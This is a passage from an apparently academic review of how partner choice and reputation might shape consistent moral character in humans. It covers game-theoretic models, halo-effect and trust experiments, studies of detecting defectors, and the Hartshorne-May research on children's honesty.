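The norm that accepts no excuses works, but it has two drawbacks. Sixty-seven people contribute in spite of hardship, each giving up 2 to provide something worth 0.75 to the others. Another 33 would have returned favours, but the first chooser turns them down because they used a real excuse. If people are patient and excuses are also hard to fake, most of those who seem to have an excuse are trustworthy, and only the flexible norm can last. If people are very impatient, neither norm can. Lie-Panis and colleagues show in their supplement that the model also has equilibria in which nobody contributes. They also prove that, for strategies that don't involve chance, every equilibrium with contributions has the same outcome as one of the two norms.

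None of these conditions depends on how much a contribution helps other people. Choosers learn about a person's patience from what he gives up to contribute, and they would learn as much from a ritual that required the same sacrifice but helped nobody. Choosers looking for reliable partners may therefore encourage strictness or displays of loyalty as readily as kindness.

In this model, people who contribute to the project are more likely to return favours, so conduct in one kind of situation predicts conduct in another. However, Lie-Panis and colleagues built this connection into the model by giving each person a single level of patience that governs both decisions. The model shows how people choosing partners could use such a connection, but it doesn't explain why people should have one general level of patience instead of being, say, patient with neighbours and impatient with money.

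### Why being predictable can pay

Wolf (2009), in *Adaptive Individual Differences*, asks why individual animals behave consistently. Some sticklebacks are aggressive throughout the breeding season and others are not, even though a stickleback that attacks intruders today could ignore them next week. The same puzzle arises for people, since a person who could adapt freely to each occasion would seem to have an advantage over one with fixed habits. In a chapter with Sander van Doorn and Franz Weissing, Wolf proposes that consistency is advantageous because others respond to it.

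The main example is the hawk-dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource worth $V$. A hawk fights and a dove gives way. A hawk takes everything from a dove, two doves get half each on average, and two hawks fight until one is injured and loses $D$, so each gets $(V-D)/2$ on average. In the simulations, $V$ is 0.3 and $D$ is 1, and the population settles where animals play hawk in 30% of encounters. Either 30% of the animals could always play hawk, or every animal could play hawk 30% of the time. The simulations moved towards the second outcome whatever mixture they started with, so each animal behaved inconsistently. Mutation and chance left only small differences between the animals.

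Wolf then adds animals that respond to an opponent's last encounter. They play dove against an animal that played hawk last time and hawk against one that played dove. If $h$ is an animal's probability of playing hawk and $C$ is the cost of paying attention in each encounter, responsive animals can spread when

$$\frac{D}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(h) > C$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ is the variance of $h$ among the other animals. If they all have the same $h$, an opponent's past reveals nothing and attention is wasted. But quite small differences are enough. With a standard deviation of 0.1, responding pays if it costs less than 0.005 per encounter, or about a twentieth of what an animal earns in one.

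An animal does better by repeating its past behavior when its opponents respond to that behavior. If it played hawk last time, a responsive opponent will play dove, so it gets 0.3 by playing hawk again but only 0.15 by switching. If it played dove, the opponent will play hawk, so it gets nothing by playing dove again but loses 0.35 on average by switching. When Wolf let responsive mutants appear after 30,000 generations, they became more common, and the other animals split into constant hawks and constant doves. The responsive animals never took over completely, because an animal that always does the same thing can do very well against them. The advantage of each strategy therefore depends on some animals using the other.

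This supports the idea that reputations can make people more consistent as well as better behaved. But an individual can be consistently aggressive, as the constant hawks are. Wolf points out that predictability can even help an individual exploit a partner, as when one parent reliably does so little that the other has to do more. The animals in the simulations also meet at random, so none can refuse a hawk and look for a dove instead. Where individuals compete for partners, Wolf expects predictability to make them more valuable, though presumably not if they predictably cheat.

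### Why careful choosers don't get rid of cheats

*Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008) models people who choose whether to trust a potential partner. If the chooser doesn't trust the candidate, both get a payoff of $s$. If she trusts him and he cooperates, both get a larger payoff, $r$. If she trusts him and he cheats, he gets 1 and she gets nothing. Some choosers trust everyone and some trust no one. Others give up some of their payoff to learn what a candidate did on a few past occasions, and they trust him only if he cooperated often enough. Candidates differ in how likely they are to cooperate, and both this likelihood and the choosers' strategies evolve.

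When nobody could check candidates' earlier decisions, trustworthiness fell to the lowest level. When people could see just one earlier decision, checking spread only if frequent mutation kept candidates varied enough to be worth checking. When they could see two or more, checking could itself maintain that variety. Evolution then sometimes produced a lasting mixture of people who always cheated and people who cooperated fairly reliably. In other cases the population cycled. Trustworthy people became common, so blind trust spread and cheats did well. People then stopped trusting, and trustworthiness recovered.

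One of the stable cases, in which $s=0.56$, $r=0.77$ and checking lowers the checker's payoff by 0.04, shows how this happens. For simplicity, we can assume that candidates either always cooperate or always cheat, and that a check always reveals which. Compared with being refused, a cheat gains 0.44 from each person who trusts blindly and nothing from those who check, while an honest candidate gains 0.21 from each person of either kind. The two do equally well when there are about eleven people who check for every ten who trust blindly. A higher proportion of checkers favors honest candidates, and a lower one favors cheats.

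Whether checking is worthwhile depends in turn on how common cheats are. It saves Ada 0.56 each time she would otherwise have trusted a cheat, so it is worth giving up 0.04 to check only if more than about 7% of candidates are cheats. Below that she may as well trust everyone, and above about 81% she may as well trust no one, because so few candidates are honest. Partner choice can therefore keep cheating down, but in these conditions it can't eliminate cheats, because checking stops being worthwhile while some remain.

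McNamara and colleagues found that mixed or unstable populations became more common as the number of observations increased from two to four, so better information did not solve the problem. They tried 100,000 random combinations of payoffs, costs and mutation rates for each number of observations. Even the better group in a mixed population need not be perfectly honest, because candidates only have to look good enough to be trusted, and after that they gain by cheating occasionally.

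The review *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* describes a similar sequence in several models. When individuals already differ, it is worthwhile to pay attention to others, and that attention then changes which traits do well. This may also explain how partner choice could start before anyone had evolved a conscience. Choosers would need only existing differences in reliability, whatever their cause, and an easy way to notice them.

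### One reputation or several

The models described so far can explain why a partner might be reliable in business from one year to the next, but not why a man who cheats at cards should lose his shop. The envelope game, the hawk-dove game and the trust game each contain one kind of interaction, and McNamara and colleagues state that they are studying differences within a single context. To explain consistency across situations, a model has to include several situations and allow people to behave differently in each.

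A constructed example, which doesn't come from a published model, shows what a pooled reputation could add. Suppose a man deals with other people at cards, in business and as a neighbour. He gains 3 by cheating in any one of these, and loses 2 in each of them where people hold it against him. With separate reputations, he loses 2 for cheating at cards and comes out 1 ahead. With a pooled reputation, he loses 2 in all three and ends up 3 behind. Even two connected reputations would be enough to deter him, since he would lose 4 to gain 3.

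This assumes that people find out when he cheats. With three kinds of dealing, the pooled reputation deters him only if the chance of discovery is at least one half. At 40% his expected loss is 2.4, which is less than he gains by cheating. So in this example he has a reason to be honest in all three settings only where discovery is likely enough, and he has none when he finds a wallet on an empty road.

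It also assumes that people will pool. The woman who calls off the shop benefits from judging him by his card play only if it predicts how he would behave in business. If card cheats usually keep honest books, she may be giving up a good partner. Pooling might help to make card play predictive. When most people pool, anyone who values his partnerships has a strong reason to play fair at cards. Those who cheat anyway will tend to be people who care little about their partnerships or can't resist a quick gain, which makes them risky business partners too. But if few people pool, plenty of reliable businessmen may cheat at cards, so cheating is weak evidence of how someone does business. Either custom might persist once established. It would take a proper model to show whether pooling could spread in a population where it was rare, because the first people to pool would be rejecting some good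 partners.

People may also be consistent across situations for reasons other than partner choice. Wolf, van Doorn and colleagues, in *The Evolution of Animal Personalities*, point out that one gene or hormone can affect several kinds of behaviour. An animal's physical condition can also change the advantages and disadvantages of several kinds of behaviour at once. A hungry animal, for instance, might have reason to take more risks with both predators and rivals. Cavailles, Kuzmics and Grube (2025), in *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli*, explain how differences in animals' states, even quite small ones, could make some more responsive than others over time and in different contexts. Their animals face a variable environment, and the explanation doesn't require partner choice. So finding that people are very consistent across situations wouldn't by itself show that partner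 choice had made them so.

### When one virtue makes another worth more

Unity of character needs another condition, because choosers can favour honesty and kindness without giving any extra benefit to people who have both. Suppose honesty gets a person partnerships worth 2 more, and kindness does the same. If the benefits add up, a person with both gets 4, so honesty is worth 2 whether or not she is kind. Selection then favours honesty in kind and unkind people alike if a person gives up less than 2 by being honest, and in neither if she gives up more.

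Now suppose that honesty and kindness together bring 7. Honesty is still worth 2 to an unkind person, but it is worth 5 to a kind one. If each virtue costs 3 to keep up, a person with one virtue ends up at −1, a person with neither at 0 and a person with both at 1. Writing $B$ for the benefit before costs, the condition for this kind of complementarity is

$$B(\text{both}) - B(\text{kind only}) > B(\text{honest only}) - B(\text{neither})$$

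People with both virtues do best here, but people with neither do better than people with only one. Selection would therefore act against having only one, and a population with neither virtue might stay that way because gaining just one would leave people worse off. A single trait that produced both virtues, such as a strong concern for other people, would avoid that stage. It would also pass both virtues on together, whereas separate genes for honesty and kindness would tend to be split up when people with different combinations had children.

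The extra benefit could come from the work that partners do together. For example, careful bookkeeping is worth more in an honest manager than in a dishonest one, because a careful thief is harder to catch. The benefit could also come from how people choose partners. A chooser might give a candidate 2 points for honesty and 2 for kindness, and accept only candidates with a total of at least 3. Although she adds the points, only a candidate with both virtues gets a partnership, so each virtue is valuable only in combination with the other. If she accepts anyone with 2 points, however, an honest person gains nothing more by being kind, so people have a reason to develop one virtue and avoid the effort of the second.

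## Experiments on how people judge character and choose partners

A shopkeeper who cheats at cards risks losing his shop only if other people take his cheating as evidence of how he does business. Experiments suggest that people often make this kind of inference, but it is harder to establish whether it makes their predictions better or worse.

### Ratings that run together

During the First World War, officers in the US Army rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership, personal qualities and general value to the service. Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, found that men rated highly on one of these were usually rated highly on the others. A correlation of 0 means two scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise exactly in step. For one group of three raters, physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28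 with character. For one judge of 137 aviation cadets, the correlation between intelligence and physique was higher, at 0.51, and the correlation between intelligence and character was 0.64, according to *Procedures in employment psychology*, a handbook that reproduces Thorndike's figures.

Thorndike complained that the correlations between the officers' ratings of different qualities were "too high and too even". If the officers had assessed each quality by itself, some pairs should have been closely related and others hardly at all. Thorndike had found that the officers' general opinion of a man influenced how they rated each of his qualities, which is known as the halo effect.

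Thorndike's figures can't show whether honest men are kind, because officers gave a single score for personal qualities, which seems to be what he calls character. That score covered industry, loyalty, dependability, freedom from conceit and selfishness, and readiness to cooperate, even if a lieutenant was loyal but conceited. Thorndike also had no measure of the men's character apart from the ratings, so he couldn't rule out that some of the correlations were real, since fit men may well have made more confident leaders.

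For *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm and friendly in one and cold and distant in the other. They asked 118 undergraduates to evaluate him. Students who saw the warm interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, and students who saw the cold one found them irritating. Smiling may really have improved his appearance, and his mannerisms presumably changed with his manner, but there is no obvious reason for his accent to have got worse. The students didn't notice that how much they liked him had affected these judgments. Those who disliked him thought his accent had put them off him, when it was closer to the truth that disliking him had made his accent irritating.

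Some psychologists use the term more narrowly. *From Halo to Conditioning and Back Again* (Rougier, De Houwer and colleagues, 2023) applies it to cases where a person's good quality affects how others judge qualities of that person they know nothing about. The woman who called off the shop fits this use, because she had never seen the man's accounts. If she had checked his books for ten years and found them spotless, but began to find them suspicious after the card game, she would be more like the students, who could hear the accent clearly. It may be sensible to fill a gap with a general impression, but usually not to let that impression override good information.

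### Whether the unity is real

Raters who judge that a person's good qualities go together may be imposing a unity that isn't there, or they may have learned that such qualities really do go together. The ratings look much the same either way, and asking more raters doesn't help much. According to *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects*, people in 11 regions of the world judged attractive faces to be more trustworthy and responsible, but they may all have been making the same mistake. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of how hospitals assess nurses, also notes that assessors may agree because they share a mistake, and cites a finding that about a third of the variation in performance ratings reflects peculiarities of the rater.

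First impressions are better tested against a measure that doesn't depend on the raters, such as students' marks. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a study of interviews, describes an experiment in which people rated photographs of university students. The raters expected attractive students to get better marks, but those students didn't. A more specific impression was partly right, since students whose faces looked conscientious did tend to get better marks.

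Honesty and kindness could be compared in the same way if researchers recorded whether people returned extra change and, separately, whether they helped someone who had fallen over. Where only ratings are available, researchers can have one group judge how a man handles money and another judge how he treats his staff. If the two groups' ratings still agree, a halo effect within individual raters can't explain the agreement, although gossip could if the groups know each other.

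Researchers can also try to remove the halo statistically. *Detection of Psychopathic Traits in Emotional Faces* took ratings of how psychopathic people looked and subtracted the part predicted by ratings of attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness and masculinity. Differences between the people being rated then explained only 5% to 7% of the variation. But this method can remove too much, because if psychopaths really are less trustworthy, subtracting trustworthiness also removes accurate information about psychopathy.

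Nisbett and Wilson's experiment shows that a general impression can distort a particular judgment, but the instructor was acting, which removed any connection that normally exists between a person's warmth and his other qualities. Judging particular qualities from a general impression might still serve the students well with people who aren't acting.

### From what someone did to what someone is like

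Moral traits seem to affect how people judge others more than other pleasant traits do. *Moral Character Predominates in Person Perception and Evaluation* (Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin, 2014) separated moral traits such as honesty from social warmth, which includes friendliness and sociability. Over seven studies, information about morality influenced people's overall impressions more than information about warmth in most of the contexts tested. It also had more influence when people judged the dead from their obituaries.

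Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015), in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, review experiments by many researchers and argue that people often judge an act by asking what sort of person would do it. In one comparison, two men each learn that their girlfriend has been unfaithful. One beats his girlfriend, and the other beats his girlfriend's cat. Participants thought that beating the woman was the worse act, but that the man who beat the cat was the worse person. If people judged character simply by adding up the wrongness of what each man did, they would have thought the man who beat the woman was worse.

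If people infer character from acts, a person's moral opinion about one thing may change how much others trust them with something different. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested this with a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. They told 195 Americans that one person had approved of pushing him, because it is better to save five lives than one, and another had said that killing is just wrong. Participants rated the second person as more moral and more trustworthy. The effect size $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, was about 1.1 for both ratings, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large.

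No money depended on the ratings, so Everett and colleagues also used a trust game. An investor decides how much money to send to another player, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to send back. In the version with real money, 144 participants each met only one of the two characters. They sent 59% of their money to the person who refused to sacrifice the stranger and 40% to the person who would have pushed him ($d=0.46$). 74% said they would rather play with the person who refused.

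Most participants opposed pushing, so they may simply have trusted people who agreed with them. Everett and colleagues conclude that agreement can't explain the whole result, because participants who approved of pushing showed no consistent preference for others who did. Agreement may still explain part of the result. If everyone slightly prefers people who agree with them and slightly distrusts people who would push, these tendencies add up for participants who oppose pushing and roughly cancel out for those who approve of it.

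The preference wasn't just a dislike of violence, because it shrank but didn't disappear when the stranger would fall through a trapdoor at the flick of a switch. In that version, participants sent 67% to the person who refused and 56% to the person who would flick it ($d=0.30$). In a further study with 292 people, participants rated someone who would push but had found the decision very difficult as more moral than someone who had found it easy, but didn't send them significantly more money. Participants seem to have cared whether the person was reluctant to kill, at least when giving ratings.

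These results are fairly direct evidence of pooling, since an opinion about trolleys has no obvious connection with returning money. They don't show that the two are actually related. Capraro and colleagues (2018) tested this by having people who had answered the trapdoor dilemma play economic games. Others expected those who refused the sacrifice to be more trustworthy and more generous. They were no more of either, so in this case people seem to have inferred a consistency that wasn't there.

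Still, participants in these experiments knew only one thing about their partner. In ordinary life, people often know how someone has behaved in several settings, and they may judge some of those settings separately. A better test of pooled reputation would show participants a trader's long record of honest deals, then show him cheating at cards, and measure whether they lend him less.

### Whether one vice cancels other virtues

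People who learn that someone is dishonest might give him no credit for being kind, or they might give him the usual credit for kindness and subtract something for the dishonesty. Only the first response would produce the complementarity between traits that unity of character requires.

Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016), in *When It's Bad to Be Friendly and Smart*, found that people value competence and sociability mostly in someone who is also moral, which makes sense because intelligence and charm can help a swindler do more harm. But the value people placed on one moral trait did not depend on whether the person had another. For example, people seem to value kindness about as much in a dishonest person as in an honest one.

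The evidence that virtue and ability complement each other is stronger than the evidence that different virtues do. But this evidence concerns how people evaluate traits, not how they choose partners. Someone who simply adds up a potential partner's virtues may still reject anyone whose total is too low.

A vice may also harm a reputation more than a virtue of the same size helps it, because people remember the vice better. In *The Role of Reputations in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, a doctoral thesis on five experiments with students, Sylwester (2010) tested whether people who hear gossip remember cheats in particular or whatever is unusual. Participants remembered uncooperative acts better than cooperative ones, whether or not they had met a lot of cooperation. A man who helps his neighbours ten times and cheats one of them may therefore become known mainly for the cheating. That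 makes cheating riskier, but it also makes his reputation a less accurate record of what he is usually like.

### Helping without checking the cost

In the envelope game, players trust a partner who agrees to help without first finding out how much he could gain by refusing. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested this with real people in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. Participants decided whether to help someone at a cost to themselves, then played a trust game. In one experiment they could choose whether to see the exact cost before deciding, and in another the researchers timed their decisions. Participants were less calculating when the next player would know how they had decided. People who helped without calculating were trusted more and were in fact more trustworthy.

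Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the cost-checking experiment with 1,306 pairs of people in the UK and published their predictions in advance. Each helper started with 10p and heard about a player who had trusted someone with 10p and got nothing back. As far as the helper knew, helping this player could cost anything from nothing to 10p. The helper could check the cost, which was always 5p, before deciding. A second participant, the observer, then decided how much of another 10p to entrust to the helper. The experimenters tripled this money, and the helper chose what share to return.

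78% of players checked the price when observers couldn't see whether they had, and 69% did when observers could. If being watched never led anyone to check, about three in ten of those who didn't check in public held back because observers could see them.

Yet helpers who didn't check really were somewhat more trustworthy, returning 48.7% of what they received, against 43.5% for those who checked. This is a useful test of private virtue because the game ended there, so helpers had no later partner to impress. But not checking is only a weak signal of trustworthiness. The gap is about a quarter of the typical spread, so in a random pair with one helper of each kind, the one who hadn't checked would return the larger share only about 57% of the time.

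Observers sent only slightly more of their money to helpers who hadn't checked than to those who had, 63.4% against 60.6%. The difference was about a third of a penny and could easily be due to chance. Among the 300 or so observers who had understood the instructions especially well, the gap was larger, 68.3% against 62.7%, and just reached statistical significance. A Bayesian analysis also gave some support to the effect in the full sample. The replication clearly supports the claims that people hide their calculating and that uncalculating helpers are more trustworthy, but gives only mixed support to the claim that observers trust them more.

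Observers may have had little reason to care whether a helper had checked. Because the experimenters tripled the money, observers got back an average of about 1.46p for each penny they sent to a helper who hadn't checked, and about 1.31p for each penny they sent to a helper who had. An observer who only wanted to make money should therefore have trusted both kinds completely. This fits the envelope game, in which Ada has reason to avoid a calculating partner only when his defections would do her serious harm.

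Engeler and Raihani also let some participants pay to punish the person who had kept the money. Again, fewer people checked the price when others would know (54%) than when they wouldn't (67%). But observers sent no more money to punishers who hadn't checked than to those who had, and the punishers who hadn't checked did not return significantly more. People apparently expect checking the price to look bad even when it doesn't affect how much others trust them.

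### Choosing a partner who is willing

People also reveal something about themselves by the partners they choose. They may have to choose between an able partner, who can provide a lot, and a willing one, who has less but is keener to share it. *Signaling Benefits of Partner Choice Decisions* (Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple model to explain why choosing the willing partner may be informative about the chooser.

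Helping costs $c$ and gives the partner $b$. The able partner provides a larger benefit than the willing one, so $b_a > b_w$, but the relationship lasts for fewer rounds on average, $n_a$ instead of $n_w$. A cooperator does better with the willing partner when

$$n_w(b_w - c) > n_a(b_a - c)$$

Take $c=1$, $b_w=3$, $b_a=5$, $n_w=5$ and $n_a=2$. A cooperator gets $5(3-1)=10$ from the willing partner and $2(5-1)=8$ from the able one, so she prefers the willing partner. A defector gets help only once before the partner stops, so he prefers the able partner, who gives 5 rather than 3. Observers can therefore infer that someone who chooses the willing partner intends to cooperate.

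Dhaliwal and colleagues supported this with nine experiments. Others judged people who chose the willing partner to be more moral and were more likely to choose them as partners. Even participants who preferred an able partner for themselves wanted to deal with people who had chosen a willing one. The inference about character was right on average, since those who chose willing partners gave away more money in a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say, and scored lower on a questionnaire about manipulativeness.

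Once the choice itself earns a good reputation, however, a defector has a reason to imitate it. Dhaliwal and colleagues reply that he will soon cheat and lose both the partner and the reputation, so the pretence isn't worth what he gives up. More generally, *Cooperating to show that you care* states that a signal stays honest if sending it is worthwhile for honest individuals and not for others. This condition holds for a clumsy cheat, but it is less clear that it holds for a careful one, who could choose a willing partner, cooperate whenever she might notice, and cheat only when she can't.

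Dhaliwal and colleagues also point out that people say they value kindness in friends and spouses more than their choices suggest, perhaps because saying so makes a good impression. This is a reason for caution about experiments that ask people what they look for in others, because participants may say they put honesty first partly to look good themselves.

### Competing to look generous

In Barclay and Willer's (2007) *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, two participants exchanged money in a game where both could gain from generosity. In one condition, a third person learned nothing about what they did. In another, the third person learned how much each had given and then played with one of them, without choosing which. In the last, the third person learned this and could choose which one to play with. People gave most when the third person would be choosing between them.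 An audience alone can't explain this, because the third person also learned what they had given in the condition without a choice. The result looks like the competition that Roberts and colleagues expect from partner choice but not from indirect reciprocity.

In a 2010 paper, Sylwester and Gilbert Roberts found that participants invested in a reputation for generosity and then got more profitable interactions with the most sought-after partners. In another of Sylwester's experiments, participants with less money were relatively more generous than those with more. The prospect of being chosen also sustained cooperation in groups where it might otherwise have declined.

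Choosers in these experiments reward the generosity they see. Participants gave more when giving could win them a partner, so some of that generosity was meant to attract choosers. A chooser may still do better with someone who is fairly generous in private and a little more so in public than with someone who is mean in both. To test this, researchers would have to measure how the chosen partners behave once other participants can no longer see or choose them. The last stage of Engeler and Raihani's game comes close, and public conduct predicted private conduct there, but only slightly.

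### Spotting a defector

Frank's argument about blushing requires that people can recognise a trustworthy partner before seeing how that partner behaves. Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested a similar ability in 1993. Groups of three strangers talked for half an hour and could make unenforceable promises to cooperate. Each person then played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. Participants predicted one another's choices better than chance.

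Several researchers obtained similar results. Brosig did so even after excluding predictions about people who had said they would defect. Reed and colleagues found that people who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep the promise than people who showed contempt. But participants in such experiments often knew about the game while they talked, so they may have been detecting lies about a decision instead of judging character.

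In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) put 105 American students into groups of three same-sex strangers and let them chat for ten minutes before telling them about the game. Each student then decided, separately for each of the other two, whether to keep $3 or pass it on, doubled to $6. Afterwards the students guessed what the others had done to them and earned a dollar for each correct guess.

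The students guessed their partners' choices correctly 109 times out of 206. Manson and colleagues calculate that chance would have produced about 108 correct guesses, given how often students cooperated and how often they guessed cooperation. If the students had ignored the conversation and always guessed "cooperate", they would have been right two-thirds of the time, because their partners cooperated 136 times. Instead, 87% of the guesses matched the choice the guesser had just made toward that partner.

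More than 90% of students treated both partners alike, so there was some consistency to detect, though only across two partners in the same game on the same afternoon. In one analysis, the students even expected more cooperation from partners who scored higher for callousness and manipulation, perhaps because such people can be charming. First impressions could therefore mislead people choosing a partner.

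People who watched the conversations on video didn't do much better. Those who knew about the game beforehand guessed at chance level. Those who didn't know came close to reliably beating chance, with 228 correct guesses compared with about 210 expected, but nearly all of their success came from judging people of the opposite sex. Manson and colleagues had not predicted this and are sceptical of an evolutionary explanation for it. They also counted four gestures that had predicted selfishness in an earlier experiment by DeSteno and colleagues: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. Students who made these gestures more often were no more likely to defect.

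The positive and negative results may differ because participants learned about the game at different times. In *We Can See Inside* (2016), Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay again found accurate predictions after face-to-face meetings when they had announced the game beforehand. Someone who is already planning to cheat may show signs of it. During ordinary small talk, nobody has yet been tempted to cheat, so there is no guilt to show. Not all results fit this explanation neatly, however. In an unannounced game, DeSteno and colleagues found that people predicted partners better after meeting them than after chatting online, and a Japanese experiment from the 1990s found accurate predictions among participants who were generally trusting.

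If this explanation is right, Frank's signals may help the cook catch the manager lying about the accounts. They help less with choosing whom to open the restaurant with, because the cook has to choose before there are any accounts to lie about. He needs evidence of a lasting disposition, and ten minutes of pleasant conversation seems to provide very little. He would do better to rely on Frank's other kind of evidence, a long clean record.

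### Short games and ancestral lives

The games are well suited to studying private virtue because researchers can guarantee that a choice is anonymous and that the players will not deal with each other again, which is almost impossible in a village or an office. If people still return money to a stranger, they are not doing it to win that stranger's cooperation later.

People who are generous in anonymous games may be acting on feelings that evolved under different conditions. *Predictable and predictive emotions*, a paper on trust between strangers, describes this explanation. If people's ancestors could seldom be sure that they would never meet someone again, selection may have favoured cooperating even when a meeting looked like the last. On this view, generosity in an anonymous game doesn't show that selection favoured being good when nobody could find out, because people may just be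 slow to believe that they won't be found out.

The games also leave out most of what would make a bad reputation harmful. The participants are mainly students or online workers, the sums are a few pence or dollars, and a player who cheats loses nothing outside the experiment. The games provide no data on reproduction or heredity, which would be needed to support a claim about social selection.

When people in an experiment fail to detect defectors, it is just as hard to infer that their ancestors would have failed too. People who lived in small groups had years to watch one another and plenty of gossip. Frank's example of the lost envelope involves someone the reader knows well, whereas the students in Manson and colleagues' study had only just met. In a closer test, people would predict which of their old friends or colleagues would return money they believed nobody could trace.

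## How consistent people's moral behaviour is, and what field studies of partner choice find

If choosy partners favoured people who are honest everywhere, people who are honest in one setting should tend to be honest in others. Psychologists first tested for this consistency on a large scale in the 1920s, with schoolchildren.

### Eleven thousand schoolchildren

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May directed the Character Education Inquiry, a five-year project at Columbia University. *Studies in the nature of character* (Hartshorne, Maller and colleagues, 1928) presents its results on deceit. The researchers gave about 11,000 pupils chances to cheat, lie or steal when it seemed they wouldn't be caught. In one test, children sat an exam, and the researchers secretly recorded their answers before handing the papers back. The children then marked their own papers with an answer key, and the researchers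 could see who had changed their answers. Other tests let children peek during a puzzle they were supposed to do with their eyes shut, exaggerate their results in an athletic contest, or keep some coins.

Dawson (1985) reports in *The Child Who Cheats* that only 6% of children never cheated. But a child who cheated in one way did not necessarily cheat in others, and the correlation between two different kinds of test was typically only about 0.2. With that correlation, if Tom behaved better than Will on one test, Tom would also behave better on a different kind of test about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

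When the researchers repeated one kind of test, copying from an answer key, about six months later, the correlation between the two sets of results was nearly 0.8. The children's behaviour was therefore stable over time, but it was not very consistent across situations. A boy who copied from a key in March would probably copy again in October, but he might well leave the coins alone. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is mostly a set of habits tied to particular situations, rather than a single quality that children have more or less of. If honesty at cards and honesty in business are as loosely connected as two of these tests, the woman who called off the shop learned rather little from the card game.

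### What averaging adds

A single test is a poor measure even of a real trait. A dishonest child may already know the answers, and an honest one may panic about arithmetic. Such accidents partly cancel out when researchers average several tests. If $k$ tests have an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ with one another, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of their average:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

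Reliability here is the expected correlation between children's averages on these $k$ tests and their averages on another $k$ tests of the same sort. For ten tests with an average correlation of 0.2 between them, it is $2/2.8$, or about 0.71. If Tom did better than Will over the first ten tests, he would also do better over the next ten about 75% of the time.

Averaging helps much less in predicting what someone will do on one particular occasion:

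| Tests averaged | Correlation with the average of as many new tests | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The last column never rises above 0.45, however many tests are averaged. A long record therefore predicts well how a business partner will behave over the years, but predicts much less well whether he will resist one large temptation. In the envelope game, giving in to that one temptation can do more harm than giving in to all the small ones together.

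People who know a child well have seen how the child behaves on many more than ten occasions. In 1983 the psychologists Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley reanalysed the Columbia inquiry's tests of helpfulness, which also correlated with one another at about 0.2 on average. The combined score on five of these tests correlated 0.61 with the child's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates. So reputations were informative about how children behaved, at least in a school where everyone met daily.

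The formula doesn't show why the tests are correlated. Brighter children cheated less in the Columbia tests, perhaps because they had less need to, and this alone would make cheating on one exam predict cheating on another. In *General and Specific Factors in Character*, Julius Maller, who had worked on the inquiry, found a common factor behind its measures and described it as readiness to give up an immediate gain for a larger one later. That is close to the single level of patience that Lie-Panis and colleagues had to assume in their model, but one factor in one set of school tests is weak evidence for that assumption.

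### The dispute over character traits

The psychologist Walter Mischel collected similar results for many traits in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), and found that the correlation between behaviour in different situations seldom exceeded 0.3. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris later used such findings to argue against the idea that people have broad virtues. In *Lack of Character* (2002), Doris accepts that people have narrow "local" traits, such as being honest when marking their own exams, but denies that the evidence supports a general honesty that would also apply to handling coins, keeping accounts and being married.

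Harman and Doris also drew on experiments in which small changes in the situation had large effects. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to give a talk, on a route that passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those told to hurry. But each student passed the man only once, so the experiment can't show whether those who stopped would also be more helpful than the others on another day. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the effect of hurry into a correlation and got about 0.4, which is larger than the usual figure for traits, but not much larger.

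Seymour Epstein defended the idea of traits in 1979 by showing that people's feelings and behaviour on one day poorly predicted those on another, but that averages over a couple of weeks often correlated at 0.8 or more. Mischel and Philip Peake replied in 1982 that averaging over repeated occasions of the same kind mainly shows that behaviour is stable over time. They measured the conscientiousness of 63 students in 19 ways, such as punctuality at lectures and neatness of notes. Even after they averaged each measure over repeated occasions, the average correlation between different measures was only about 0.13.

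The two sides seem to disagree less about the numbers than about which one matters, since by the Spearman-Brown formula the average of even Mischel and Peake's 19 measures has a reliability of 0.74.

Someone choosing a partner can learn a good deal about a person's general conscientiousness from a broad record of their behaviour, but neither camp offers much help in predicting how punctual a student will be for a lecture next Tuesday.

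In 2001 William Fleeson proposed treating a trait as a spread of behaviour instead of a fixed level. He asked people several times a day, for two or three weeks, how they had just been acting. Each person's behaviour varied a great deal, but the average of one half of a person's reports closely matched the average of the other half. In 2014 Fleeson and colleagues argued that the same is true of moral character. However, much of this evidence consists of people's own reports, and someone who thinks of himself as honest may report honest behaviour even when he acted dishonestly.

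The philosopher Christian Miller argues instead in *Moral Character* (2013) that most people have neither virtues nor vices but "mixed traits", which are stable across many situations and combine good and bad motives. A typical person wants to profit by cheating but also wants to think of himself as honest, so he cheats a little when it is safe, but not so much that he would have to call himself a cheat. On this view, people are predictable only to someone who knows which features of a situation they respond to. Mixed traits also closely resemble the rough rule that might do best under partner choice, which is to be honest unless there is plainly no chance of being discovered.

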